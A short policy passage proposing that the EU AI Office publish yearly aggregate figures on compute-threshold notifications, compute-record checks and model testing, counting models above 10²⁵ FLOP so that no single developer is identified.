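Parliaments can question a regulator without seeing the reports it receives. The size of the AI Office's safety unit became public because Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. A regulator could publish this sort of information every year, including how many notifications it received, how many arrived late, how often it asked for compute records, how many figures it checked against chip records, and how many models it tested as a result. Such a report would show whether the system was working without revealing how much compute any developer used.

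The regulator would still have to choose its categories carefully. If it reported that one unreleased model had crossed 10²⁷ FLOP, rivals could probably guess whose it was. It could avoid this by counting the models above the EU's existing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which dozens have crossed, and publishing the total only at the end of the year.
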